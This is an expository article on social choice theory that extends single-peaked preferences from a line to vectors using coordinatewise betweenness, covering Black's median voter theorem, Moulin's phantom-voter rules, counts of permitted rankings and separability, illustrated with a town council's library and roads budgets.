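# Single-peaked preferences over vectors: coordinatewise betweenness and what follows from it

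## Single-peaked preferences on a line

Single-peaked preferences are a concept from social choice theory, which studies how a group can turn its members' differing preferences into one decision. A person has single-peaked preferences over an ordered list of options when one option is the favourite and the others get worse with each step away from it in either direction. The idea suits decisions about quantities, such as a tax rate, a price or a thermostat setting. Majority voting works far better when everyone's preferences have this shape. Many decisions fix several quantities at once, such as a tax rate and a defence budget. Each option is then a vector, a list with one value, or coordinate, for each quantity. The theory for vectors grew out of the theory for a single quantity and borrows most of its vocabulary.

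### A budget with five levels

Suppose a town council must set the yearly library budget at 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 thousand pounds. Each councillor has a preference, meaning a strict ranking of the five levels from best to worst. The level a councillor ranks first is their peak. The preference is single-peaked if, of any two levels on the same side of the peak, the councillor always prefers the nearer one. Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2019) point out in *Arrow on domain conditions* that the results that follow still hold if there is a tie at the top or between two levels on opposite sides of the peak, but can fail with other ties.

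For a councillor whose peak is 30, this requires only ranking 20 above 10 and 40 above 50. The ranking 30, 20, 40, 10, 50 qualifies, as does 30, 40, 50, 20, 10, in which the councillor prefers any increase to any cut. The ranking 30, 50, 40, 20, 10 does not, because it places 50 above 40. The condition does not restrict comparisons between a level below the peak and a level above it, so this councillor may prefer 10 to 40 even though 40 is closer to 30. It depends on the order of the levels, not the distances between them. Six rankings with peak 30 meet the condition, and across all five peaks, 16 of the 120 possible rankings do.

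Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022) prove in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* that a ranking is single-peaked exactly when its best two options, its best three, and so on each form an unbroken stretch of the order. The last-ranked option must therefore be at an end of the order, here 10 or 50.

### Black's condition and Arrow's betweenness

The Scottish economist Duncan Black introduced the condition in 1948, in an article on how committees decide. His committee votes on every pair of motions and adopts the motion, if there is one, that wins a simple majority against each of the others. There can be at most one such motion, as Vlek notes in *Duncan Black*, since two of them would have to defeat each other. Black arranged the motions along a horizontal axis and drew each member's preferences as a curve above it. He assumed that some arrangement gives every member's curve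 a single peak, though different members' peaks may be at different motions.

Kenneth Arrow, who had reached the idea independently, restated it in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) without mentioning peaks. He defined y as between x and z when the order runs x, y, z or z, y, x. His condition is that if y is between x and z, and a person likes x at least as much as y, then that person prefers y to z. Once a ranking starts to fall on the way from x to z, it keeps falling. For strict rankings, the condition is equivalent to ruling out valleys, in which someone prefers both x and z to the option between them.

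The two formulations are equivalent on a line. Suppose a ranking has no valleys, and y is between the peak and z. The person prefers the peak to y, so they must also prefer y to z, which is Black's condition. Now suppose a ranking has a valley at y, with x on one side and z on the other. The peak is not y, so it lies to one side of y, say the side of x. Then y is between the peak and z, yet the person prefers z to y, so Black's condition fails. This second half relies on the peak lying on one side of y or the other, which is always true on a line but does not carry over to vectors.

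Arrow's version extends more easily to other settings because it uses "between" instead of "left" and "right". Options on a map or in a table of budgets need not have a left-to-right order, but one option can still lie between two others.

### Why the median peak wins

Majority voting over three or more options can produce a cycle in which each option loses to another. Arrow's example in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) has three voters choosing among disarmament, cold war and hot war. The first ranks them in that order; the second ranks cold war first, then hot war, then disarmament; the third ranks hot war first, then disarmament, then cold war. Two of the three prefer disarmament to cold war, two prefer cold war to hot war, and two prefer hot war to disarmament.

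No arrangement of the options on a line makes these three rankings single-peaked, because each option comes last for someone and only the options at the two ends of a line can come last.

If an odd number of voters are all single-peaked on the same order, the median of their peaks beats every other option in a pairwise majority vote. Let m be this median and z any lower option. The voters whose peaks are at m or higher form a majority. For each of them, m is either their peak or lies between their peak and z, so they prefer m to z. The same argument in reverse shows that m beats any higher option. This is Black's median voter theorem, and its proof uses only the voters' peaks and the betweenness condition.

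With an even number of voters, there can be two middle peaks. If six councillors have peaks at 10, 10, 20, 40, 40 and 50, the middle peaks are 20 and 40, and no level from 20 to 40 loses to any other. Black dealt with such cases by giving one member the power to break ties.

Majority preferences have no cycles further down the ranking either, at least when the number of voters is odd. Suppose there were a cycle among three options x, y and z, with y between x and z on the line. If a majority prefers x to y and a majority prefers z to x, at least one voter belongs to both majorities, because each contains more than half of the electorate. That voter ranks y below both x and z, which single-peaked preferences rule out. The same argument rules out a cycle in the other direction. The majority ranking is therefore a consistent ordering. This is compatible with Arrow's impossibility theorem, which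 shows that no reasonable method of combining rankings works for every possible set of them, because here the rankings must be single-peaked.

### Voting rules and false reports

Black's theorem takes the voters' preferences as given. In practice a council has to ask for them, and councillors may lie. To study this, theorists use a social choice function, or rule, which picks one alternative for every list of individual preferences. The domain is the set of preferences that people are allowed to have. Four properties of rules come up often.

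- A rule is *strategy-proof* if nobody can ever get an outcome they prefer by reporting a false preference, whatever the others report.
- It is *unanimous* if it picks an alternative whenever everyone ranks that alternative first.
- It is *anonymous* if the outcome stays the same when voters swap preferences with one another.
- It is *tops-only* if the outcome depends only on the reported peaks.

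A rule can be unanimous, anonymous and tops-only without being strategy-proof. One example takes the mean of the reported peaks and rounds it to the nearest level. Suppose three councillors have peaks 10, 20 and 50. The mean is about 26.7, so the budget is 30. If the councillor at 20 reports 10 instead, the mean drops to about 23.3 and the budget becomes 20, that councillor's true peak.

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that if voters may hold any ranking, and at least three alternatives can win, then every strategy-proof rule is a dictatorship, meaning that one fixed voter's favourite always wins. Because the theorem requires that voters may hold any ranking, it does not apply when preferences are restricted to those that are single-peaked on a fixed order.

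The median rule, which picks the median of the reported peaks, is strategy-proof on this smaller domain. With peaks 10, 20 and 50, it sets the budget at 20. The councillor at 50 would like more, but any report of 20 or above leaves the median at 20, and a report of 10 lowers it to 10. Likewise, the councillor at 10 would like less, but can only leave the median at 20 or raise it. But everyone has to know the order beforehand, and the rule has to require ballots to respect it. Elkind and colleagues point out that if the rule worked out the order from the ballots, a manipulator could change the order.

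### Moulin's phantom voters

The median is one of a family of strategy-proof rules on a line. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, found all such rules that are also anonymous and tops-only. With n voters, each rule fixes n + 1 levels in advance, combines them with the n reported peaks, and chooses the median of the resulting 2n + 1 numbers. Kim Border and James Jordan later interpreted the fixed levels as the peaks of "phantom" voters, whose ballots never change, and the term is still used. If all the phantoms have the same peak, they outnumber the real voters and that peak is always chosen, so the rule is strategy-proof only because no report affects the outcome.

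Requiring unanimity removes rules of that kind. One phantom must then sit at each end of the list, where the two cancel out, and the rule needs only the remaining n − 1:

outcome = median of (p₁, …, pₙ, b₁, …, bₙ₋₁),

where the p's are the reported peaks and the b's are the phantoms. Real voters now outnumber phantoms, so the outcome always falls between the lowest and the highest real peak. No other level is better for everybody, which means that these rules are also efficient.

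Three councillors therefore call for two phantoms. Keep the real peaks at 10, 20 and 50, and move the phantoms around.

| Phantoms | All five peaks in order | Outcome | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 50 | 10, 10, 20, 50, 50 | 20 | picks the median real peak |
| 10 and 10 | 10, 10, 10, 20, 50 | 10 | picks the lowest real peak |
| 50 and 50 | 10, 20, 50, 50, 50 | 50 | picks the highest real peak |
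| 30 and 40 | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 30 | resists cuts that only some councillors want |

With phantoms at 30 and 40, the budget is 30, which is no councillor's favourite. The councillors at 10 and 20 want a smaller budget, but their peaks are already below the median, so reporting lower numbers does not move it. If the councillor at 20 reports 40 or 50, the budget rises to 40, which is worse for that councillor. The councillor at 50 wants a larger budget but can only lower it, for instance to 20 by reporting 10.

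The same rule can be described by thresholds, the number of councillors needed to keep the budget at or below each level, which depend on where the phantoms are. The median of five peaks is the third lowest, so the budget is at or below a given level when at least three of the five peaks are. No phantom is at or below 20, so it takes all three councillors to keep the budget at or below 10 or 20. One phantom is at 30, so two councillors are enough to keep the budget at or below 30. Both phantoms are at or below 40, so one councillor is enough to keep it at or below 40.

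The argument just given for the councillors also shows, in general, that rules of this kind are strategy-proof. Showing that there are no others is harder. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, gives a full proof, in part because Moulin's omits many details. When every report but one is fixed, the levels that the remaining voter can bring about form an unbroken stretch from some α to some β. Strategy-proofness requires the rule to choose that voter's best level in the stretch, which is the voter's peak if it lies inside and the nearer end otherwise. The outcome is therefore the median of α, β and the peak. Weymark then builds up the general formula by adding voters one at a time. Anonymity is used at the end to ensure that the parameters depend on how many voters are in a group and not on who they are. Each phantom is then the outcome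 when some number of voters report the lowest level and all the others report the highest.

Without anonymity, lists of particular coalitions replace the thresholds, and a rule may need one parameter for every subset of voters. A simple non-anonymous rule requires the chair's consent for any cut.

The tops-only requirement excludes some strategy-proof rules. Suppose the council votes by majority between 10 and 50 and never considers any other level. This rule is strategy-proof and anonymous, but it is not tops-only, because a councillor whose peak is 30 may prefer either 10 or 50. Weymark shows that a strategy-proof rule for single-peaked preferences is tops-only exactly when the levels it can choose form an interval. A unanimous rule can choose every level, so every unanimous strategy-proof rule is tops-only.

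Moulin's theorem leaves the choice of phantoms open, and strategy-proofness doesn't settle it because every rule in the family is strategy-proof. Majority support is one reason to prefer the plain median. In the example with phantoms at 30 and 40, two of the three councillors would rather have 20 than the 30 they get. In *Peak-Robust Voting Rules*, Nakada and Yoshimura (2026) give another reason, which does not depend on strategic behaviour. They require that a rule never choose an option that could lose a majority vote to an unchosen one, whatever the voters think about options other than their peaks. They also require that shifts among the most extreme peaks not change the outcome. Together with efficiency, these conditions single out the median when the number of voters is odd.

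### What changes with two budgets

Suppose the council also sets a roads budget, with the same five levels. A councillor whose favourite is 30 for each has the peak (30, 30). Of the combinations (30, 10) and (10, 30), the first is nearer to the peak in the library budget and the second is nearer in the roads budget, and they are neither on the same side of the peak nor on opposite sides in any useful sense. We could list all 25 combinations in a single column, but some very different budgets would then be next to each other. In dictionary order, for instance, (20, 10) comes straight after (10, 50), and there is no reason to expect anyone's preferences to rise and fall smoothly along such a list.

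The proofs on the line relied on every peak being at, above or below any given option. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, note that Black's result breaks down once candidates can differ on two or more dimensions. Moulin ended the abstract of his 1980 article by observing that single-peakedness itself does not carry over directly to two dimensions. Asking which voting rules work for vectors first requires a definition of when one vector lies between the peak and another. Applying Arrow's three-place relation to one coordinate at a time gives a possible definition.

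## Betweenness between vectors and the definition built on it

Suppose a decision has several parts, each with its own ordered list of possible values. The product set, or grid, is the set of all vectors formed by choosing one value from each list. The council's two budgets form a grid of 25 vectors, and three yes/no decisions form a grid of eight. The lists can differ in length and in what they measure, so one coordinate might be a tax rate and another a speed limit.

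Using the whole grid assumes that a choice in one part never rules out a choice in another. A council that could spend no more than 60 thousand pounds in total could choose from only some points on the grid, and the definitions below would need adjusting.

### Comparing one coordinate at a time

Write a vector with K coordinates as x = (x₁, …, x_K). The vector y is between x and z when, in every coordinate k,

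x_k ≤ y_k ≤ z_k or x_k ≥ y_k ≥ z_k.

Bonifacio (2025), in *Pareto-undominated strategy-proof rules in economies with multidimensional single-peaked preferences*, gives the definition in this form for perfectly divisible goods, and it works equally well when each coordinate has only a few levels. The inequalities can run in opposite directions in different coordinates. They are weak, so x and z both count as between x and z.

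With the library budget written first and the roads budget second, (20, 40) is between (30, 30) and (10, 50), because 20 is between 30 and 10 and 40 is between 30 and 50. The vector (20, 20) is not between them, because its roads budget of 20 is outside the range from 30 to 50, and one coordinate out of range is enough to rule a vector out.

The box between x and z is the set of all vectors between them. It contains every combination of the levels from x to z in each coordinate. The box between (30, 30) and (10, 50) has three library levels and three roads levels, so it contains nine vectors. With two coordinates, the box is a single row or column if x and z agree in one of them, and otherwise a rectangle with x and z at opposite corners.

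The vectors (10, 10) and (30, 30) are both between (10, 30) and (30, 10), because they are the other two corners of the same rectangle. The two outer vectors each cost 40 thousand pounds, while the two between them cost 20 and 60 thousand. Coordinatewise betweenness does not depend on the total or on any other combination of the coordinates. It therefore suits people who think about each budget separately better than people who care mainly about the overall bill.

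In decision theory, the "betweenness axiom" is the unrelated idea that someone who prefers one lottery to another should rank any random mixture of the two between them.

### Boxes and shortest paths

A box also has a description in terms of distance. Count the steps needed to get from one vector to another when each step moves one coordinate by one level. This is the city-block distance, because a person walking through a city with a rectangular street plan covers ground in the same way. If each level is numbered by its place in its list, the distance is

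|x − z| = |x₁ − z₁| + … + |x_K − z_K|.

Going from (30, 30) to (10, 50) takes four steps, two down in the library budget and two up in the roads budget. These steps can come in six orders, giving six shortest paths that together pass through all nine vectors in the box.

In general, y is in the box between x and z exactly when

|x − z| = |x − y| + |y − z|.

In a single coordinate, going from x_k to z_k by way of y_k takes no extra steps if y_k is between them. If y_k is outside that range, the trip takes two extra steps for each level by which it overshoots, one going out and one coming back. The total number of steps is the sum over the coordinates, and extra steps in one coordinate cannot be recovered in another, so the two sides are equal only if there is no overshoot in any coordinate. For example, going from (30, 30) to (10, 50) by way of (20, 20) takes 2 + 4 = 6 steps instead of four,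 because the roads budget drops by one level and then has to rise again.

The equation also holds exactly when y lies on a shortest path from x to z. If it holds, a shortest path from x to y followed by a shortest path from y to z has length |x − z|, so it is a shortest path from x to z. If it fails, every path from x to z through y is longer than |x − z|. Nehring and Puppe, in *The Structure of Strategy-Proof Social Choice*, use shortest paths to define betweenness on any network of alternatives, including the grid.

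The spacing of the levels affects distances but not boxes. If the council replaced its level of 40 thousand pounds with one of 31 thousand and measured distance in pounds, the distances would change, but every box would contain the same combinations of levels. With straight-line distance, however, the equation holds only for points on the straight segment from x to z. The only vector strictly between (30, 30) and (10, 50) would then be (20, 40), and moving the level of 40 could leave none.

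### The definition

Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti (1993), in *Generalized median voter schemes and committees*, introduced the extension of single-peaked preferences to vectors. Peleg and Sudhölter (1999), in *Single-peakedness and coalition-proofness*, restate their definition using city-block distance. A strict ranking of the grid is multidimensional single-peaked with peak p if p comes first and y ranks above z whenever y differs from z and

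|p − z| = |p − y| + |y − z|.

In *Maximal Domains of Preferences Preserving Strategy-Proofness for Generalized Median Voter Schemes*, Barberà, Massó and Neme (1999) state the same condition in terms of boxes. They require y to rank above z whenever y differs from z and is in the box between the peak and z. The overshooting argument shows that the two versions are equivalent. With only one coordinate, this box is the line segment from the peak to z, and the definition reduces to Black's.

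The 1999 article calls the whole grid a "box" and the set of vectors between two given ones a "minimal box". It also notes that Shigehiro Serizawa called these single-peaked preferences "cross-shaped". Chatterji and Zeng (2017), in *Random Mechanism Design on Multidimensional Domains*, use the same definition but also let the values of a coordinate form a branching tree instead of a list.

For a councillor whose peak is (30, 30), the table shows how each vector must compare with (10, 40), a library budget of 10 and a roads budget of 40.

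| Roads budget | Library 10 | Library 20 | Library 30 | Library 40 | Library 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | worse | open | open | open | open |
| 40 | (10, 40) itself | better | better | open | open |
| 30 | better | better | peak | open | open |
| 20 | open | open | open | open | open |
| 10 | open | open | open | open | open |

The box between the peak and (10, 40) contains six vectors, so the other five, including the peak, must rank above (10, 40). Only (10, 50) must rank below it, because (10, 40) is in the box between the peak and (10, 50). The councillor can rank the other 18 vectors above or below (10, 40). One of these is (40, 30), which is one step from the peak, while (10, 40) is three steps away. A councillor who strongly objects to any overspending on the library may still prefer (10, 40) to (40, 30). Similarly, on a line, two levels on opposite sides of the peak can be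 ranked in either order.

The definition uses only boxes that have the peak at one corner. Arrow's condition for a line rules out a valley in any triple of options. With two or more coordinates, extending that condition to all triples of vectors would rule out every strict ranking. If a person ranks w last, u differs from w only in the first coordinate, and v differs from w only in the second, then w agrees with u or v in each coordinate and so is between them. It also ranks below both, which makes it a valley. Black's condition avoids this problem because it restricts only comparisons outward from the peak, so only Black's can serve as a definition here.

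Bonifacio's version of the definition lets people be indifferent between some vectors, but if one vector is in the box between their peak and another vector, they must strictly prefer the first.

### A partial order around each peak

Given a peak p, we call y at least as near to p as z when y is in the box between p and z. Every vector is at least as near as itself. Two different vectors can't each be at least as near as the other, because each would have to be between p and the other in every coordinate, which would make them equal. If x is at least as near as y, and y is at least as near as z, then x is at least as near as z, because in each coordinate x is between p and y, and y is between p and z.

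A relation with these three properties is a partial order, meaning that it can leave some pairs unranked. Around the peak (30, 30), the vectors (30, 10) and (10, 30) are unranked, since neither is in the box between the peak and the other. A vector with fewer steps to go is not always nearer in this sense. For example, (40, 30) has fewer steps to go than (10, 40), but the two are unranked.

A ranking is multidimensional single-peaked with peak p exactly when it is a linear extension of this partial order, meaning a complete ranking that respects it. The peak must come first because it is in every box that starts from it, which makes it at least as near as everything else. The definition's other requirements are all comparisons in the partial order. Chan and Pak (2023) survey results on counting linear extensions in *Linear extensions of finite posets*.

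Every vector p is the peak of at least one such ranking. One example orders the vectors by their number of steps from p, fewest first, with ties broken in any way. If y is in the box between p and z and differs from z, it is fewer steps from p than z is, so it ranks higher, as the definition requires.

A small change to this construction shows that any pair the partial order leaves open can be ranked either way. Suppose y is not in the box between p and z, and z is not in the box between p and y. We can list the vectors in the box between p and y first, in order of steps from p, and then list the rest in the same way. This ranking respects the partial order, because any vector between p and a member of the box is also in the box. It also places y above z, since z is not in the box. Swapping y and z gives a ranking that places z above y.

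Everyone with peak p must rank y above z exactly when y is in the box between p and z. Nehring and Puppe also work in the opposite direction, starting from a set of permitted rankings and defining y as between x and z when every permitted ranking with peak x places y above z. For the multidimensional single-peaked rankings of a grid, this definition recovers the boxes.

Each open pair can go either way, but the choices are not independent. Suppose each budget can only be 10, 20 or 30, and a councillor's peak is (10, 10). Nine pairs are open. If this councillor ranks (30, 10) above (10, 20), preferring two extra steps on the library to one on roads, that settles five of the other eight. For instance, (20, 10) must rank above (30, 10), and so above (10, 20). And (10, 20) must rank above (10, 30), so (30, 10) does too.

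### Counting the rankings that remain

The number of pairs (y, z) that a peak p settles can be calculated from a count for each coordinate. This is the number of pairs of values (a, b) in which a is between the peak's value and b, including pairs with a equal to b. The product of these counts is the number of pairs in which y is in the box between p and z, since y is in the box when it is between p and z in every coordinate. Subtracting the number of vectors in the grid removes the pairs in which y and z are the same.

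In a grid with two levels for each of two budgets, each coordinate has three such pairs, so the peak determines the order of 3 × 3 − 4 = 5 of the 6 pairs of vectors. The peak comes first, the opposite corner comes last, and only the order of the two vectors in the middle can vary. There are four peaks and two rankings for each, so 8 of the 24 possible rankings are multidimensional single-peaked.

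With three levels for each of the two budgets, there are nine vectors and 36 pairs of distinct vectors. The number of pairs whose ranking follows from the definition depends on where the peak is. In each coordinate, we count the pairs of values in which one value lies between the peak and the other, including pairs of equal values. There are six such pairs if the peak is at an end of the list and five if it is in the middle. We multiply the counts for the two coordinates and subtract the nine pairs that match a vector with itself. This gives 6 × 6 − 9 = 27 ranked pairs for a corner peak, 6 × 5 − 9 = 21 for a peak in the middle of an edge, and 5 × 5 − 9 = 16 for the central peak.

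Each position of the peak needs its own argument for counting the rankings. For a corner peak, a ranking amounts to writing the numbers 1 to 9 in the squares of the grid so that they increase along every row and column leading away from the peak. Chan and Pak give the hook-length formula of Frame, Robinson and Thrall, which counts these arrangements. The formula assigns each square a count that includes the square itself and the squares further from the peak in its row or column, then divides 9! by the product of these counts. The counts are 5, 4 and 3 in the peak's row, 4, 3 and 2 in the next, and 3, 2 and 1 in the last. Their product is 8,640, so there are 362,880 / 8,640 = 42 rankings.

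If the peak is in the middle of an edge, such as (20, 10), we can group the vectors by library budget into a left column at 10, a middle column at 20 and a right column at 30. A higher roads budget is always worse within a column, so the order inside each column is fixed. A ranking is then a string of nine letters, three each of L, M and R, that records which column each successive vector comes from. A vector in the middle column must come before its neighbours on either side, so at every point in the string, M must have appeared at least as often as L and at least as often as R. Building the strings one letter at a time gives 2 strings with one of each letter, 16 with two of each and 192 with three of each. Chan and Pak mention this type of partial order, whose linear extensions are counted by the Kreweras numbers.

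When the peak is in the centre, the other eight vectors form a ring in which corners alternate with vectors in the middle of an edge. Each corner must rank below both of its neighbours, so the vector ranked second must be one of the four in the middle of an edge. Removing it leaves a row of seven vectors with a corner at each end, and every corner must still rank below its neighbours. The number of ways to rank these seven equals the number of ways to write 1 to 7 in a row so that they alternately fall and rise, which is the Euler number 272. The central peak therefore allows 4 × 272 = 1,088 rankings.

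| Position of the peak | Peaks of this kind | Pairs settled, out of 36 | Rankings for each peak | Rankings in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 4 | 27 | 42 | 168 |
| Middle of an edge | 4 | 21 | 192 | 768 |
| Centre | 1 | 16 | 1,088 | 1,088 |
| All positions | 9 | | | 2,024 |

Of the 362,880 possible rankings of the nine vectors, 2,024 are multidimensional single-peaked, or about one in 180. Ordinary single-peakedness, with the nine vectors placed on a single line, is stricter and allows 2⁸ = 256 rankings. The last-ranked vector must be at one end of the line, and the same holds for the remaining vectors each time one is removed, so there are two choices at each of eight steps.

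On the council's grid, with five levels for each budget, a corner peak such as (10, 10) determines the order of 200 of the 300 pairs, and the central peak (30, 30) determines 96. The corner peak alone allows 701,149,020 rankings, a figure listed in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences under *Number of n X n Young tableaux*. That is a tiny fraction of the roughly 1.6 × 10²⁵ rankings of 25 vectors, but the allowed rankings can still differ widely on how to trade libraries against roads.

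As the number of coordinates grows, the peak determines the ranking of a smaller share of the pairs. With K yes/no decisions, each peak determines the ranking of 3^K − 2^K pairs. For three decisions, that is 19 of 28 pairs, which leaves 48 possible rankings for each peak. For ten decisions, it is 58,025 of 523,776 pairs, or about one in nine.

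## What the definition implies about peaks and monotonicity

Because the peak ranks strictly above every other vector, a multidimensional single-peaked preference has exactly one peak, even in Bonifacio's version, where some other vectors can tie. In their 1993 article, Barberà and colleagues used this link to treat the vector chosen by a voting rule as if it were a preference of the whole group. A peak does not identify a single preference, however, since many rankings can share it.

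### Moving away from the peak

If a councillor's peak is (30, 30), then at (40, 20) the library budget is one level too high and the roads budget one level too low. Raising the library budget to 50 makes things worse for this councillor, as does cutting the roads budget to 10, and doing both is worse than doing either alone. In general, changing any number of coordinates makes things worse if each new value is farther from the peak than the old one and on the same side, because the old vector is then in the box between the peak and the new one.

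Councillors with the same peak may disagree about other changes. A move from (40, 20) to (30, 10) corrects the library budget but takes the roads budget further from its peak, and a move from (40, 20) to (10, 20) takes the library budget past its peak.

The second-ranked vector is always a single step from the peak, because the box between the peak and any vector farther away contains a third vector that ranks between them. The last-ranked vector is a corner of the grid that differs from the peak in every coordinate, because from any other vector at least one coordinate can move farther from the peak, which gives a lower-ranked vector. If the peak is (10, 30), the worst budget must be (50, 10) or (50, 50).

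On a line, the best few options always form an unbroken stretch around the peak. On a grid, if a vector is among the best few, so is every vector in the box between it and the peak, but the best few together need not form a box. For a peak at (30, 30), the best five could be (30, 30), (40, 30), (50, 30), (30, 40) and (30, 50), which form an L.

Bonifacio points out that ordinary consumer preferences, in which more of every good is better, are a special case if the amount of each good has an upper limit. The peak is then the bundle with the maximum amount of every good. The box between the peak and a bundle z contains exactly the bundles that have at least as much of each good as z, so for this peak the definition requires only that more is better.

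The definition also describes what an outsider can infer from a peak. Suppose a planner knows a councillor's peak and that the councillor's view of each budget on its own is single-peaked, but not how the councillor weighs libraries against roads or whether the councillor minds overspending more than underspending. The planner can safely infer that the councillor prefers y to z if, in each coordinate where they differ, every single-peaked ranking with that peak favours the value in y. This happens exactly when y is in the box between the peak and z. Chatterji and Zeng (2023), in *Decomposability and Strategy-proofness in Multidimensional Models*, call preferences that respect all such inferences "semi-separable". *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) offers a similar intuition: an option between the peak and another is at least as good as the other,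 whichever criterion the person considers most important.

### Checking a preference slice by slice

A slice is the set of vectors that agree in all coordinates but one, such as the five budgets that spend 50 on roads. The projection of the peak onto a slice is the vector in the slice with the peak's value in the coordinate that varies. For example, the projection of (30, 30) onto the slice with 50 for roads is (30, 50). In 1999, Barberà and colleagues stated that a preference is multidimensional single-peaked exactly when it meets two conditions.

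- On every slice, the preference is single-peaked in the ordinary sense.
- On every slice, the best vector is the projection of the overall peak.

A preference that meets the projection condition is *top-separable*. The 1999 article gives no proof of the equivalence, but there is a short one.

Suppose a preference is multidimensional single-peaked with peak p, and let y and z be two vectors on a slice whose free coordinate is k. They agree in every other coordinate, and any value is between the peak's value and itself, so y is in the box between p and z exactly when y_k is between p_k and z_k. On the slice, the definition therefore becomes Black's condition for a line with peak p_k, which gives both conditions.

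Now suppose that a preference with peak p meets both conditions, and let y be a vector other than z in the box between p and z. We can change z into y one coordinate at a time, in any order. Each change stays on a slice and replaces z_k with y_k, which is between p_k and z_k. The slice is single-peaked with its best point at p_k, so the change is an improvement unless y_k = z_k. By transitivity, y ranks above z. For example, if the peak is (30, 30), then (20, 50) ranks above (10, 50) and (20, 40) ranks above (20, 50), so (20, 40) ranks above (10, 50).

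The equivalence also reduces the work of checking a ranking. Within a slice, it is enough to check that each step towards the projection is an improvement, so across the grid only neighbouring vectors need to be compared. The council's grid has 40 neighbouring pairs, wherever the peak is. Comparing these pairs implies all 96 comparisons required for the central peak and all 200 for a corner peak. With ten yes/no decisions, 5,120 neighbouring comparisons imply all 58,025 required.

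### Why both conditions are needed

A councillor who cares mainly about the total bill can satisfy the slice condition without satisfying the projection condition. Suppose the councillor wants to spend 60 thousand pounds in total. Each thousand above or below that total adds a loss of 1, and each thousand by which either budget differs from 30 adds 0.1. The favourite is (30, 30), which has no loss. With the roads budget at 50, the best library budget is 10, and with the roads budget at 10, it is 50. Whenever one budget is fixed, the loss grows steadily on both sides of the best value for the other, so every slice is single-peaked. But this councillor ranks (10, 50) above (30, 50), although (30, 50) is in the box between the peak and (10, 50).

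Bonifacio's article first describes multidimensional single-peaked preferences informally. With the amounts of the other goods held fixed, a person's welfare rises up to a critical amount of each good and then falls. This councillor's preferences fit that description but not the article's formal definition, which requires the critical amount to be the same on every slice, because the councillor's critical amount depends on the other budget.

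For the opposite failure, Chatterji and Zeng's 2023 article has an example about where to put two public facilities along a railway. The first can go at station 2, 4, 6 or 9, and the second at station 3 or 8. A metro connects the urban stations, which run from 4 to 9, so a resident may not care about their order along the railway. One resident ranks the possible pairs as follows, from best to worst:

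(2, 3), (2, 8), (4, 3), (4, 8), (6, 3), (9, 3), (9, 8), (6, 8).

Station 2 is the best site for the first facility wherever the second one goes, and station 3 is the best site for the second wherever the first one goes, so the ranking is top-separable. But with the second facility at 8, the resident ranks the sites for the first, from best to worst, 2, 4, 9, 6. This order is not single-peaked, because 6 is between 2 and 9 but is ranked below 9.

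Chatterji and Zeng use this example to introduce multidimensional hybrid preferences. In each coordinate they mark off a stretch of the list, such as the urban stations. Normally a value between the peak's value and another value must be better than that other value, but they drop this requirement when the in-between value is strictly inside the stretch. The projection condition still applies everywhere. The hybrid condition becomes top-separability if the stretch covers the whole list in every coordinate, and multidimensional single-peakedness if the stretch is a single value in every coordinate.

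### Separability

A preference is separable if the ranking of two values of a coordinate does not depend on the values of the other coordinates. Someone with a separable preference can say whether they prefer a library budget of 10 or 50 without knowing the road budget. Top-separability requires this only when one of the two values is the peak's. As Chatterji and Zeng noted in 2017, a top-separable preference can reverse its ranking of two non-peak values when the other coordinates change.

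Multidimensional single-peaked preferences can do the same. Suppose a town must choose a small, medium or large library, numbered 1, 2 and 3, and decide whether to build a school next to it, with 1 for no school and 2 for a school. A resident whose peak is (2, 1), a medium library and no school, might have this ranking:

(2, 1), (1, 1), (3, 1), (2, 2), (3, 2), (1, 2).

This preference is multidimensional single-peaked. A medium library is best with or without the school, and the resident prefers no school whatever the library's size. The resident prefers a small library to a large one without the school, but the reverse with the school, perhaps because a small library would then be overcrowded. The preference is therefore not separable.

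This can happen only with two values on opposite sides of the peak, because the definition fixes the order of any two values on the same side. A preference whose peak is at a corner of the grid has all the values of each coordinate on one side, so it is always separable. For other peaks, the best value in each coordinate is the same on every slice, but the rest of the order may vary. To define a person's ranking of a single coordinate, Chatterji and Zeng's 2023 article therefore holds the other coordinates at their values in the peak. Under this convention, the resident ranks the library sizes in the order medium, small, large.

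A separable preference may also fail to be multidimensional single-peaked. For example, a resident with a separable preference may like a medium library least, with or without a school, so their ranking of library sizes has a valley. A separable preference ranks the values in each coordinate in the same order on every slice, so the projection condition always holds. It is therefore multidimensional single-peaked exactly when its ranking in each coordinate is single-peaked.

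The grid with three library sizes and two school options has six vectors and 720 possible rankings, few enough to count every case.

| Condition | Rankings that meet it |
|---|---|
| Top-separable | 96 |
| Separable | 60 |
| Multidimensional single-peaked | 52 |
| Separable and multidimensional single-peaked | 40 |

For a peak at (2, 1), write the other five vectors in a row as (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 2), (3, 2), (3, 1). Multidimensional single-peakedness and top-separability both require (1, 2) and (3, 2) to rank below each of their neighbours in the row, which leaves 16 rankings. Each of the other five peaks also has 16 top-separable rankings, because top-separability does not depend on the order of the library sizes. Each of the four corner peaks has only five multidimensional single-peaked rankings, so there are 4 × 5 + 2 × 16 = 52 such rankings in total.

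A separable ranking combines one of six orders of the library sizes with one of two orders of the school options, and each combination allows five rankings of the vectors. Four of the six library orders are single-peaked, so 4 × 2 × 5 = 40 rankings are both separable and multidimensional single-peaked. The 12 multidimensional single-peaked rankings that are not separable all have a medium library in the peak.

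### Yes/no decisions

If every coordinate has only two values, a preference is multidimensional single-peaked exactly when it is top-separable. This is because each slice then contains just two vectors, and any strict ranking of two options is single-peaked.

It remains to show that top-separability and separability are the same here. If a preference is top-separable, the peak's value ranks above the only other value on every slice, so the order of the two values never changes and the preference is separable. Conversely, if a preference is separable, the two values have the same order on every slice. The peak's value ranks above the other on the slice through the peak, since the peak is the best vector overall, so it does on every slice, and the preference is top-separable.

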